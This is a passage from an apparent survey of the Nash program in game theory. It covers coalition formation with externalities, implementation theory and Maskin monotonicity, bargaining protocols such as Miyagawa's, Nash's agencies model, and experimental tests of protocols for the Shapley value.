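- If players 1 and 2 compete, winning is worth 14 − 9 = 5 to player 2 and 13 − 9 = 4 to player 1. Player 2 wins and pays 4, so the payoffs are 9, 10 and 4.
- If player 1 already represents player 2, player 3 can get 9 by staying out, so player 1 has to pay 9.
- To unite everyone, player 1 would have to pay 10 to player 2 and 9 to player 3, which leaves 5. Player 1 prefers to stay out and get 9.

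The three together get 23 instead of 24. If outsiders gained nothing from coalitions they hadn't joined, player 1 could get player 2 to join by giving them 1 and player 3 by giving them nothing, so the full group would form. The payoffs averaged over all six orders would then be the Shapley value of 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

Maskin proved for three players that the full group forms whenever there are no positive externalities, and that players' average payoffs equal their Shapley values whenever there are no externalities. De Clippel and Serrano show that neither result extends to four players. In one of their examples, which has no externalities, the players form two pairs that make 110 in total, although all four together could make 120.

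### Who can walk away

According to de Clippel and Serrano, other protocols reach an efficient outcome despite externalities. These include the procedures that Inés Macho-Stadler, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein studied in 2006, and Hart and Mas-Colell's 1996 protocol, in which a proposer whose offer is refused may have to leave.

In the public-good example, suppose that a refused proposer always leaves. If player 1's offer fails, the others share 14, so player 1 offers them 7 each and keeps 10, more than the 9 from leaving. Players 2 and 3 similarly keep 11 and 12 when they propose. The average payoffs are again 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Free riding causes no trouble because a player can leave only by making an offer that is refused, and an accepted offer gives that player more.

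De Clippel and Serrano instead let players choose whom to bargain with before they bargain. Each group divides its worth by a rule that gives the Shapley value when there are no externalities. Every player prefers 9 to their share of the 24, so if the players announce their choices in turn, the first stays out and the other two form a pair. The full group would have to be worth more than 28.5 for every player to prefer staying in it.

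Free riding can also cause delay. McQuillin and Sugden's result for the takeover game with a deadline requires that no merger help an outsider, but here every merger of two players does. Two periods before the end, players 1 and 2 expect 14.5 in total if they wait. If they merge, they expect 13.5, which is their 12 plus half of the 3 gained by merging with player 3 in the last period. So they wait, and so does every other pair. No one merges until the last period, when there is time for only one merger, and the players together make 22 on average.

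Waste can also occur without externalities. In an example from De Clippel and Serrano, three players make 18 together, and the pairs make 16, 14 and 12. Players 1 and 2 get 7 and 6 in the full group but 8 each as a pair, so they leave player 3 out. Player 3 would join for 1, which would leave 8.5 for each of the others, but the fixed sharing rule doesn't allow this.

Whether the full group stays together can also depend on how the rule counts externalities. Macho-Stadler and her co-authors average a coalition's worth over the ways the outsiders might be organised. Suppose only player 1 can free ride in the public-good example, and let α be the weight on the case where the other two cooperate. In the full group, player 1 then gets 7.5 + 3α and player 2 gets 8 − 1.5α. Player 1 wants to stay only if α is above 1/2, and player 2 wants to keep player 1 only if α is below 2/3.

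### Which worths a strategic game can produce

The derivations so far start with a strategic game and calculate the worths from it. Chan asks the reverse, whether some strategic game produces a given list of worths.

Chan defines a *composite game* for each way of dividing a strategic game's players into coalitions. Each coalition acts as a single player who picks strategies for all its members and receives the sum of their payoffs. A cooperative game is *implementable* under a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, if there is a single strategic game whose composite games all have solutions that give every coalition its stated worth. This differs from implementing a solution concept with a protocol because Chan's game reproduces the worths without determining how to divide them.

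For coalitions to have definite worths, all solutions of a composite game must give the same payoffs, as Nash required of a game with values. The game between the couple choosing between baseball and the theatre has three equilibria with different payoffs, so neither player has a definite worth alone.

For two players, Chan's construction looks like a prisoner's dilemma. To reproduce a pie of size 1 that the players can only get together, each chooses "alone" or "together", with these payoffs:

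| | Player 2: alone | Player 2: together |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: alone** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| **Player 1: together** | −2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Two players acting separately each choose "alone", whatever they expect the other to do, and get 0. If they form a coalition, both choose "together" and the coalition gets 1.

With three players, each has four strategies, one for each coalition they could belong to. If the choices fit together, each coalition's members split its worth equally. A player who names a coalition that its other members don't all name is penalized, and a penalty of 90 is enough for the workshop. For example, if the owner names the pair with player 2 but both workers name only themselves, the owner gets −90 and the workers get 31 each. A player acting alone does best by naming only themselves, and a pair acting as one does best when both members name the pair. So the composite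 games give 0 to a lone player, 54 to the owner and one worker together, and 60 to all three together.

Chan proves that this construction works under Nash equilibrium for every strictly superadditive partition function. When some mergers bring no gain, as with the two workers in the workshop, Nash equilibrium is still enough for characteristic functions. For partition functions in that case, Chan needs trembling-hand perfection, because an indifferent coalition might act as if it had split up, which changes what outsiders get.

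Every superadditive list of worths can therefore come from some strategic game. But the strategies in the construction are only labels, and the payoffs are chosen to produce the given worths, so the theorem doesn't help decide whether 54 is the right number for a real workshop.

Chan also expects any implementable game to be at least superadditive, because players who merge can go on acting as they did before. The three-firm market is a counterexample. Two of the firms earn a total of 1/8 when all three compete, but only 1/9 as a cartel. The cartel would like its rival to believe that it will keep selling 1/2. But if the rival believed this and sold 1/4, the cartel would do better to cut its sales to 3/8. The rival therefore expects a cut and sells more. The market implements its own partition function by definition, so implementable games needn't be superadditive.

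### Bargaining without the worths

A theorist can also skip the worths and let the players bargain directly over a strategic game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, do this with a multi-stage "proposer commitment" procedure for any number of players. As in Nash's two-player model with threats, which inspired the procedure, players commit to their threats. When payoffs are transferable, Hart and Mas-Colell can link the procedure to the Shapley value.

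They also show that when payoffs aren't transferable, the usual coalitional function can be inadequate even in a pure exchange economy, where people only trade goods they already own. This is surprising because a group that withdraws from such an economy can still trade among its members, and outsiders can't reduce what it gets. Kohlberg and Neyman use this fact to prove that Harsanyi's value and the Shapley value agree in exchange economies with transferable payoffs. Their proof adds up the payoffs of a group's members, so it doesn't carry over to economies where payoffs aren't transferable.

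Cao (2011), in *Remarks on Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, finds that the procedure's threats can behave counter-intuitively and that in two-player zero-sum games the expected payoffs may differ from von Neumann's value. The second problem seems more serious because two players with exactly opposed interests have nothing to bargain over. Both problems disappear if the players carry out all threats only at the end, a variant that Hart and Mas-Colell had suggested. This variant always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with two players, but Cao (2013), in *Bargaining and cooperation in strategic form games with suspended realizations of threats*, gives a counterexample showing that it may have none with three or more.

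## Conditions for an informative reduction

Chan could reproduce any superadditive list of worths by choosing payoffs to fit it. A theorist who is equally free to choose the protocol can reach any division. How informative a successful protocol is therefore depends on what the theorist put into the rules.

### A protocol that supports anything

Suppose someone who knows the workshop game writes the following rule. Each player names a division of the 60. If all three name the Shapley value, (38, 11, 11), they get it, and otherwise they all get nothing. Everyone naming (38, 11, 11) is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who names something else loses their share. Serrano says this trick was folklore among people working on the Nash program.

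The rule also has bad equilibria. If all three players name (20, 20, 20), they get nothing, and no player can change this alone because the other two would still be naming the wrong division. When the solution contains many divisions, as the core does, the players can also get nothing in equilibrium by naming three different ones. This can happen with three or more players even if they may name only divisions in the solution, but not with two, since either could switch to the other's choice.

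Bergin and Duggan, in *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, avoid the bad equilibria with a different rule for three or more players. Each player names a division in the solution. If all of them, or all but one, name the same division, they get it. Otherwise they get a default division, also from the solution, that the rule fixes in advance. Every outcome is then in the solution, and every division in the solution is an equilibrium outcome, because one dissenter can't change the result. If the solution is empty, like the core of the voting game, each player instead names a number and receives it as a payoff. That game has no equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a higher number.

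Every solution concept has a supporting non-cooperative game for every cooperative game with at least three players. In the supporting game for the Shapley value, each player has only one possible message.

Stricter equilibrium requirements don't make a reduction informative. The earlier rule pays (38, 11, 11) only if all three players name it. If they speak in turn and the first two have named it, player 3 gets 11 by repeating it and nothing otherwise. Player 2 therefore repeats it too, and player 1 names it. This is the only subgame-perfect outcome, so the protocol now has the uniqueness that people admire in the alternating-offers game. But the same rule works equally well with (54, 3, 3) or (1, 58, 1), so the result gives no reason to prefer the Shapley value to any rival.

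### Rules that don't mention utilities

Whoever writes the trivial rule has to know the players' payoffs to write the answer into it. Bergin and Duggan propose to assume the rule-writer lacks this knowledge, as in *implementation theory*, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead people to a desired outcome when the rule-writer doesn't know their preferences. Its basic object is the *game form*, which lists the possible moves and the physical result of each combination of moves, such as who gets which slice. Adding the players' utilities turns a game form into a game. Constitutions, legal codes and company charters are rules of this kind, since they don't refer to anyone's utility.

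A useful protocol should therefore be a game form whose equilibria match the solution for a wide class of utilities. In the pie example, a rule that gives the players (2/3, 1/3) if both name that split, and nothing otherwise, supports the Nash bargaining solution when u2 = √x2. If player 2's utility is instead proportional to x2, the solution is an even split, but the rule still gives (2/3, 1/3). The rules of the alternating-offers game also stay the same, but player 2 now refuses offers that a risk-averse player would have accepted, and patient players settle close to an even split.

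Many protocols for coalitions restrict offers to the payoffs V(S) that a coalition S can reach, so their rules change whenever utilities do. Serrano argues that one can often fix this by letting a coalition propose any redistribution of the goods its members own. Bergin and Duggan agree for economies of privately owned goods, but not where outsiders can affect what a coalition gets. They give a simple case where the core has a protocol whose rules depend on utilities, but no game form has Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria that match the core.

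Their own game forms for the core run in continuous time, and players can upset a proposal by making a rival one. The versions for the α-core and the β-core differ in when outsiders can punish a coalition that leaves. A theorist who starts from v(S) doesn't have to choose between them, because the characteristic function already includes an assumption about punishment. Hermida-Rivera, McQuillin and Tvede instead define outcomes independently of the characteristic function, as sets of transfers among members of the same coalition, and find that game forms exist for most of the main solutions.

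No such repair works for the egalitarian solution, which equalises the players' payoffs. In the pie example it requires x1 = √(1 − x1), which gives player 1 about 0.618 of the pie. If player 2's utility is instead written as 2√x2, the condition becomes x1 = 2√(1 − x1), and player 1's share rises to about 0.828. But player 2 ranks every gamble the same way under both scales and so will behave the same way in any game form, which means the outcome can't change. Serrano takes this argument from Dagan and Serrano's *Invariance and randomness in the Nash program for coalitional games* (1997). He adds that the rules of any protocol for the egalitarian solution, including one that Bossert and Tan published in 1995, must change when a utility scale changes.

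Scale invariance was one of Nash's axioms, and here it follows from requiring fixed rules. The argument doesn't apply when payoffs are amounts of money, because doubling them then means paying twice as much. It therefore doesn't rule out an equal split of the workshop's 60.

### What Nash equilibrium alone cannot reach

In 1977 Eric Maskin found a further condition that a solution must meet if a game form's Nash equilibria are to match it. Suppose the solution picks an outcome x, and preferences then change, but no outcome that a player ranked at or below x moves above x in that player's ranking. *Maskin monotonicity* requires the solution to still pick x.

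Suppose x is an equilibrium outcome of a game form, and preferences then change without any player coming to prefer an outcome they previously liked no more than x. Before the change, each player liked x at least as much as anything they could reach by deviating. That is still true afterward, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium. If the equilibrium outcomes match the solution, the solution must still include x.

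The Nash bargaining solution violates this condition. Suppose both players value pie in proportion to its size, so that the solution is an even split, and the possible outcomes include lotteries over divisions. Player 2 likes a lottery no better than the even split if player 2's average share is at most half. Now change player 2's utility from x2, player 2's share, to √x2. Because the square root curve bends downwards, the average of √x2 in a lottery is never more than the square root of the average share. Each of those lotteries is therefore still worth no more to player 2 than the even split, which is worth √0.5.

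The even split has therefore not fallen in either player's ranking. It has risen relative to a coin toss for the whole pie, since player 2 used to value the two equally and now values them at 0.707 and 0.5. Monotonicity requires the solution to stay at the even split, but the Nash bargaining solution moves to (2/3, 1/3). So no game form can have Nash equilibria that match the Nash bargaining solution for both of player 2's utility functions.

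Vartiainen (2011), in *Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program*, proves that the same holds for every efficient and symmetric solution that picks one division of the pie. The running example can illustrate this. By the argument above, a monotonic solution of this kind would have to pick the even split when u1 = x1 and u2 = √x2. It would also have to pick (2/3, 1/3), as follows:

- Rescale the utilities so that both players get 1 at (2/3, 1/3). Every other division then gives them less than 2 in total.
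- Raise player 2's utility for the divisions that give player 1 less than two thirds, and player 1's for those that give player 1 more, until every division gives a total of 2. This problem is symmetric, so the solution picks the division where both get 1, which is (2/3, 1/3).
- Return to the real utilities. This only lowers the value of other divisions, so (2/3, 1/3) falls in nobody's ranking and the solution must still pick it.

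Vartiainen (2006), *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, shows that the smallest efficient and symmetric rule that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium selects every efficient division that is at least as good for each player as a coin toss for the whole pie. In the pie example, these are the divisions that give player 1 between a half and three quarters. They include both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions, so Nash equilibrium alone can rule out very lopsided outcomes but can't decide between the two solutions.

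According to Serrano (1996), *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation*, the core is the only major cooperative solution that is Maskin monotonic. If no coalition prefers anything it can arrange itself to an outcome x, this remains true when preferences change, as long as x doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. The other solutions need a stronger equilibrium concept than Nash equilibrium, which is why so many of their protocols rely on subgame perfection.

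### Ways round the obstacle

Because a subgame-perfect equilibrium also depends on what players would do at stages they never reach, a solution can violate monotonicity and still have an exact protocol. J. V. Howard found one for the Nash bargaining solution in 1992. Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, gives a four-stage game form that works for a whole family of solutions. For the Nash solution and the pie, its rules are:

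1. Player 1 names two probabilities, p1 and p2, which add up to at least 1.
2. Player 2 either agrees to them or replaces them with another pair that has the same product. If player 2 agrees, player 2 moves next, and otherwise player 1 does.
3. The player who moves next can quit and receive the whole pie with their own probability, in which case the other gets nothing, or can propose a division.
4. The other player accepts the proposal or instead takes the whole pie with their own probability.

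Suppose player 2 has replaced the pair. Player 1 can offer player 2 p2² of the pie, the least player 2 will accept, and keep 1 − p2². Or player 1 can quit, which is worth p1. Player 2 gets nothing if player 1 quits, so player 2 chooses the largest p2 that still leaves player 1 willing to propose.

| Product named by player 1 | Player 2's choice of p2 | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.350 | 0.714 | 0.490 |
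| 0.380 | 0.630 | 0.603 |
| 0.385 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| 0.400 | None keeps player 1 from quitting, so player 2 agrees to the pair and quits | 0 |

Player 1 therefore names the highest product the pie allows, with the pair (0.667, 0.577), and the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. A risk-averse player 2 would accept a third of the pie instead of a 57.7% chance of all of it, while a player who valued pie in proportion to its size would insist on 57.7% of it. Player 1 anticipates this reply, so a change in player 2's attitude to risk can change the outcome even though neither player ranks the even split any lower than before.

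Miyagawa's rules satisfy every requirement so far. They refer only to pie and probabilities, and they work for a broad class of utilities. But the Nash product appears in the second rule. If player 2 must instead keep the smaller of the two numbers the same, and the other stages don't change, the game leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If player 2 must keep their sum the same, it leads to the relative utilitarian solution.

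This protocol would help an arbitrator who has already chosen the Nash solution but doesn't know the players' utilities. It does much less to explain why negotiators would reach that solution on their own. The alternating-offers game explains this better because its rules involve only shares and turns, and the Nash product arises from the players' reasoning.

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, conclude that game forms with at most three stages can implement almost any choice rule if there is at least one private good. Miyagawa also shows that every bargaining solution that doesn't depend on the utility scale satisfies a condition Abreu and Sen proved necessary for subgame-perfect implementation.

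Another way around monotonicity is to implement the solution only approximately. Suppose that the rules give the solution's division with probability 99% and a uniformly random share of the pie with probability 1%. If player 2 values pie in proportion to its size, the random share is worth the same as half the pie for certain. If u2 = √x2, it is worth the same as 0.444 of the pie. Replacing the random share with 0.47 for certain would therefore make player 2 worse off in the first case and better off in the second. Because the original outcome falls below this alternative in player 2's ranking when we move from the first case to the second, monotonicity no longer forces the solution to keep it.

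Vartiainen (2011) uses this idea to approximate, as closely as one likes, any solution that gives both players something. His rules are artificial, since whoever names the larger whole number wins some disputes. Nash's smoothed demand game uses the same idea with more natural rules. Players move simultaneously, and the equilibrium is always slightly off the solution and carries a small risk of no deal.

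Duman and Trockel (2016), in *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, modify Rubinstein's game so that it gives the Nash solution exactly, without taking a limit. But Serrano comments in a 2020 survey that this counts as sound implementation only for very restricted classes of preferences.

Haake and Trockel (2007), in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*, keep Nash equilibrium and change what the players choose between. They start from an example of Howard's in which two players can choose S, worth 1 to each, or V, worth 0 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. The Nash solution picks S. If V becomes worth 0.75 to player 1, the solution moves to V, although player 1 still prefers S and player 2 still prefers V.

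Suppose the players choose between bargaining rules instead, such as "always S" and "the Nash solution". In the original problem both rules lead to S, so Haake and Trockel count both as correct. In the new problem, player 2 gets 1 from "always S" and 2 from the Nash solution. "Always S" now ranks below the Nash solution for player 2, so it can stop being correct without violating monotonicity.

Suppose a rule gives the same payoffs as the Nash solution, and the players' utilities then change. If the rule hasn't fallen relative to the Nash solution in any player's ranking, it must still give every player at least as much. Since the Nash solution is efficient, the payoffs must be exactly the same. Haake and Trockel prove that with three or more players, there is a game form whose Nash equilibria select exactly the rules that give the Nash solution's payoffs. The proof works for every efficient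 bargaining solution, so it doesn't favor Nash's. Even if the players agree on the Nash solution, someone who knows their utilities still has to work out the outcome.

### Enforcement, and what a protocol is a foundation for

Someone must enforce every rule in this section. The trivial protocol needs an enforcer who will leave the workshop idle after a mismatch, even though all three players would then prefer to renegotiate and share the 60. Nash acknowledged this need in 1953, when he asked for "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments."

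Serrano argues that non-cooperative theory needs outside enforcement too, against theorists who conclude that only cooperative theory relies on it and that non-cooperative agreements enforce themselves. A cooperative solution recommends payoffs without saying how to impose them. In a non-cooperative game, when two prisoners both defect, something still has to make the stated outcome happen, just as most economic models assume that courts protect property. Serrano also rejects the claim that implementation theory differs from the Nash program because it needs a planner, since the players themselves could design the rules.

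This seems right, but some protocols are still more informative than others. In the alternating-offers game, the courts only have to uphold a deal that both sides have accepted. In Nash's model with threats, the umpire has to make both players do something they both regret. The more often a protocol needs someone to override everyone's wishes, the less we learn from it about people who bargain without an umpire.

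The need for judgement also affects the dispute over the word "foundation". Serrano reports that some authors, including Abhinay Muthoo in a 1999 book, hold that a cooperative solution's relevance depends mainly on whether it has a non-cooperative protocol. But nearly every solution has one if "protocol" means any game form with the right equilibria, so the claim can't be right in that sense. Vartiainen (2011) says the real test is whether a solution has an appealing mechanism, meaning one that is simple and similar to those people use. He then wonders whether looking for a good mechanism is a different problem from looking for a good solution.

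Harsanyi claimed more modestly in 1974 that protocols help us identify and evaluate the assumptions about bargaining behaviour behind a solution. Even an artificial protocol can do that. For a protocol to count as a foundation, its result should also survive small changes in the rules. Britz and colleagues reach a weighted Nash solution under almost any rule for choosing proposers, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol no longer gives the Shapley value if someone other than the refused proposer may have to leave. Serrano points out that nobody has yet worked out which features a procedure must have to lead to a given solution.

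### When the players don't know each other's utilities

So far, the players have known each other's utilities and only the designer has not. This knowledge lets player 1 predict player 2's replies in Miyagawa's game. Players would not need it under rules that gave each of them a best move whatever the others did. According to Serrano's 2020 survey, however, Mizukami and Wakayama found that the only solutions based purely on utilities that such rules can reach are dictatorial.

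A small doubt about each other can be enough for players' bargaining to have a definite result. The standard example is *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, in which each player has a small chance of being stubborn and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. When the players can make offers very frequently, it no longer matters who makes offers when. Abreu and Pearce later used similar reasoning for threats, in a model that also has possibly stubborn players and a war of attrition.

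In the pie example, suppose both players have an interest rate of 5%, player 1 insists on two thirds and player 2 insists on a half. Giving in is worth √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 to player 2, and getting a half is worth √(1/2) ≈ 0.707. Player 1 must give in at a rate that makes player 2 willing to wait:

0.05 × 0.577/(0.707 − 0.577) = 0.22 a year.

The same calculation for player 2 gives

0.05 × (1/2)/(2/3 − 1/2) = 0.15 a year.

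Player 1's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster, so player 2 almost certainly gives in at once when stubborn types are rare enough. The same happens for any demand above 1/3 by player 2, so the players end up at the Nash division, (2/3, 1/3).

The calculations here do not use the order of offers. This answers one of the main complaints about protocols, that their results depend on arbitrary details. However, the calculations add the assumption that the possible stubborn types include one who demands roughly two thirds, which no negotiator could easily check.

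When players have substantial private information, such as what an asset is worth, the cooperative side also needs a new solution. Roger Myerson derived one from axioms in 1984, generalising Nash's. Geoffroy de Clippel, Jack Fanning and Kareen Rozen connect it to a protocol in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts under Incomplete Information* (2022). They assume that the private information becomes public, or at least verifiable, by the time the players carry out their agreement. The players can therefore sign a contract that depends on it, such as one that splits an oil field's profits based on how much oil there is.

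"Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information" studies equilibria in which the players always agree. As bargaining frictions vanish, every efficient limit of these equilibria belongs to Myerson's solution, under mild conditions. The important assumption is that the players' private information becomes verifiable by the time the contract is carried out, so they can't gain from a lie that will be exposed.

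### When the players can't use lotteries

Nash's argument also assumed that players can agree on a lottery, which makes the set of reachable payoffs convex. Suppose instead that two players can't use lotteries, and can reach any pair of payoffs between 0 and 1 in which at least one of them gets no more than 0.4.

| Solution | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
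| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Relative utilitarian | (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) | Both of these and every lottery between them |

Without lotteries, the usual extension of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is wasteful here, since player 1 could get a payoff of 1 without reducing player 2's. The Nash solution no longer gives a single answer. Serrano reports that Herrero studied alternating offers without convexity in 1989 and found that the equilibrium payoffs converge to points where a curve of constant Nash product touches the frontier, of which there can be several. In 2019, Qin and colleagues published protocols that select from the Nash solution's answers in such cases.

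Peitler treats the change between the two columns as a fault in Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solutions. Someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. So if a group chooses as one rational person would, an option it selects without lotteries should still be among its choices when lotteries become available. To this axiom Peitler adds one for ties (if two options are both optimal, so is any lottery between them), efficiency, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, and the weaker independence condition that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share. Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all of these axioms.

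The proof for two players starts from a symmetric set like the one above. Efficiency and symmetry pick (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Once lotteries are available, the two new axioms extend the choice to every lottery between these pairs, which gives exactly the pairs with the largest sum. Any other problem in which both aspiration levels are 1 fits inside a set of this shape and touches its edge, so weak independence implies that the problem's solution also consists of the pairs with the largest sum.

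For an arbitrator this is a serious argument, and Peitler notes that the American Arbitration Association says it decides clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. The argument is weaker for a reduction, where there is no single decision-maker. Two people who both want an indivisible object may well agree to toss a coin because each prefers the toss to losing, and that is not irrational.

Peitler's protocol works without convexity, but it reaches only the optimal outcomes that give every player something. With two players, no protocol can do better. If both value pie in proportion to its size, every division is optimal, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose some game form has one equilibrium that gives player 1 everything and another that gives player 2 everything. If player 1 uses their strategy from the first and player 2 uses theirs from the second, each player's strategy leaves the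 other with nothing, whatever the other does. Neither can gain by deviating, so (0, 0) is also an equilibrium outcome, as when both demand the whole pie in the demand game.

### Stable sets

The stable set, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed in 1944, is the oldest cooperative solution and the hardest to reduce. A division x *dominates* y if some coalition can by itself give its members what x gives them, and they all prefer x to y. A set of divisions is *stable* if no division in it dominates another and every division outside it is dominated by one inside.

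In the voting game, the divisions (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) form a stable set. Moving from one of them to another benefits only one player, who can't win a vote alone. In any other division, at least two players get less than 1/2, and those two could take 1/2 each. But the game has infinitely many other stable sets. For example, all divisions that give player 3 exactly 0.1 form a stable set.

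This makes it unclear what a protocol's equilibria ought to match. A single division isn't stable by itself here. A stable set describes a standard of behaviour that a society might follow, and a game can have many such sets. Some games have none, as William Lucas showed in the late 1960s with a ten-player game.

Serrano's 2020 survey lists stable sets as the only main solution without a protocol. It mentions only an approach that Harsanyi suggested in 1974, which nobody in the Nash program had followed up. Vincent Anesi's *Noncooperative Foundations of Stable Sets in Voting Games* (2010) is at least a partial exception. It relates stable sets to a model in which legislators bargain without being able to commit to future policies. The model covers voting, where a winning coalition can impose what it likes, but not games like the workshop, in which a coalition's worth depends on who is in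 it.

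## Nash's agencies model and laboratory tests

Half a century after proposing his program, Nash returned to it in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008), which uses a computer to study a three-player game. The players cannot make contracts about shares, but each may accept another as their agent, and whoever ends up representing all three divides the gains as they please. Agents have a reason to be generous because the game repeats, and players rarely accept an agent who was stingy before.

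### Voting for an agent

All three players together make 1, a player alone makes 0, and each pair has some worth in between. Each round has up to three steps:

1. Each player votes to accept one of the others as agent, or accepts nobody. If there are several acceptances, a random draw picks the one that counts. If there are none, the players usually vote again, but with a small probability the round ends.
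2. The new agent, who now represents a pair, and the remaining player vote on whether to accept each other, under the same rules. If this vote finally fails, the pair split their own worth equally and the third player gets nothing.
3. The player who represents everyone divides the 1.

Players don't choose directly how often to accept. Each sets a demand d, and a formula turns it into a probability of accepting:

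a = 1/(1 + exp((d − u)/e)).

Here u is the payoff the player expects from that agent, based on past rounds, and e measures how gradually the player reacts. A player who gets exactly what they demand accepts half the time. At e = 0.05, a player who gets 0.1 less than they demand accepts only 12% of the time. In equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by changing a demand or a payment.

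The step 2 voting rules, applied to two players dividing a pie they value in proportion to its size, show how this works. An agent who gives away more keeps less but gets accepted more often. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

agent's share − other player's share = e × (1 − a/2)/(1 − a).

Suppose e is 0.05 and a failed vote ends the round 5% of the time. Each player then accepts in about 32% of votes, the agent keeps 0.53, and the players together average 0.96. If a failed vote ends the round only 0.1% of the time, each player accepts in less than 1% of votes, but the agent still keeps 0.53 and the players together average 0.95. Nash found the same with three players. When the players can nearly always vote again, they can wait for the other side to give in, with little loss of efficiency.

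As e shrinks, the split approaches one half each, which is the Nash bargaining solution for this pie. But Nash was surprised to find that the split becomes unequal if the two players have different values of e. The smoothed demand game has the same weakness if the players assign different odds to agreement. Nash argues that uncertainty about exactly how much the players could obtain together would affect both alike. That makes equal values reasonable, but it is still an assumption of symmetry.

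### Forty-two equations

With three players, the equilibrium consists of 18 acceptance probabilities and 24 payments, so Nash had to solve 42 equations numerically. The number falls to 21 if two players are in the same position and to 7 if all three are. One of Nash's student assistants, Alexander Kontorovich, found the first solution by an automatic search in the seven-variable case. The team then changed the game in small steps, using each solution as the starting point for finding the next.

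Nash gives detailed results for two games in which only players 1 and 2 can make anything as a pair.

| Worth of players 1 and 2 as a pair | Agencies model | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.341, 0.341, 0.318 | 0.389, 0.389, 0.222 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 2/3 | 0.364, 0.364, 0.272 | 0.444, 0.444, 0.111 | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 |

The model gives player 3 far more than the Shapley value does. When the pair of players 1 and 2 is worth only 1/3, its worth has no effect on the nucleolus but slightly raises the pair's payoffs in the model. When the pair is worth 2/3, the model's payoffs are the most equal of the three.

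The method stops working when the pair is worth more than about 0.7. The equations then require player 3 to accept the pair's leader with a negative probability, which is impossible. Nash set that probability to zero, but other variables soon ran into the same problem. He found a similar limit when one player belongs to both valuable pairs, as the owner does in the workshop. A pair there makes 54 of the 60, or 0.9, so the model gives no division for the workshop. Nash suspected that some games have no single value. If all three pairs are strong, two players may learn that they are natural allies and leave out the third.

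The model replaces an enforceable division with an enforceable transfer of authority, which is closer to how a committee or a company works. But it restricts players to one formula for reacting to each other, and a player might gain by reacting in some other way. Nash acknowledged this, and called the design of such a model a matter of "artistic discretion". He spent more than a year on a variant in which robotic attorneys helped the players to cooperate. The variant failed with three players because two of them gained too much by hiring an attorney together.

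### People as agents

Nash thought that experiments were the right way to learn how people play games, and he helped with one at Axel Ockenfels's laboratory in Cologne. Selten designed the procedure and chose ten three-player games. Participants elected agents by rules similar to those in Nash's model, but they could reason however they liked and did not set numerical demands.

Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, report that electing agents was quite successful at getting groups to cooperate efficiently. Within a single round, a strong player who became agent often divided the money roughly as the Shapley value and the nucleolus recommend. Over all rounds, though, players' earnings differed little, and an equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of groups. Part of the reason is that groups tended to vote selfish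 agents out, and players responded in kind to both generosity and meanness. All players had the same power to refuse an agent, however much their coalitions were worth.

The experimental results agree with Nash's calculations only in direction, since both are more equal than the Shapley value. In most of the ten games, the pairs were too strong for Nash to compute the model's solution, so the experiment couldn't test the model's numerical predictions. The experiment also doesn't show that the Shapley value fails in a single negotiation, because an agent who expects to need the same people's votes later has good reason to share.

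### Demands against offers

*An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) tested two protocols for the Shapley value with 176 students in Osaka. Players make demands in Winter's protocol and offers in Hart and Mas-Colell's, which was tested in the version where a proposer whose offer is refused always leaves. In theory, all four players in a group will cooperate under both protocols.

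Each student played four games twice, with new partners and a new role each time. The games let the researchers check Shapley's axioms one by one. In game 1, the group makes 100 and the Shapley value is about (22, 24, 24, 30). In game 2, player 1 adds nothing to any coalition and so has a Shapley value of 0. Game 3 is the sum of these two games, and game 4 doubles game 1.

All players who could add value cooperated in 62% of groups under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, which use offers, but in only 40% under Winter's, which use demands. The average squared distance between the payoffs and the Shapley value was 803 with offers and 1,021 with demands, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Full cooperation failed under Winter's rules mostly because players left too early. In 77 of the 176 cases where the first speaker was not player 1 of game 2, the first speaker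 joined a coalition before the fourth player had spoken.

When the whole group cooperated, payoffs under Winter's protocol were closer to the Shapley value than those under the offer-based protocol. Under Winter's protocol, average payoffs did not differ significantly from the Shapley value for any of the four players in games 1, 3 and 4. Under the offer-based protocol, the averages of at least three players differed from it in every game, and payoffs were closer to an equal split. Proposers also tended to include the player who added nothing, since that player could force the proposer out by refusing.

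However, Winter's protocol did not reach these averages in the way the theorem describes. In equilibrium, the first mover asks for all the value they add by joining the others, which for player 1 in game 1 is 40, compared with a Shapley value of 22. Chessa and colleagues scored first movers' requests from 0 for the Shapley value to 1 for the equilibrium amount.

| Game | Hart and Mas-Colell's offers | Winter's demands |
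|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.22 |

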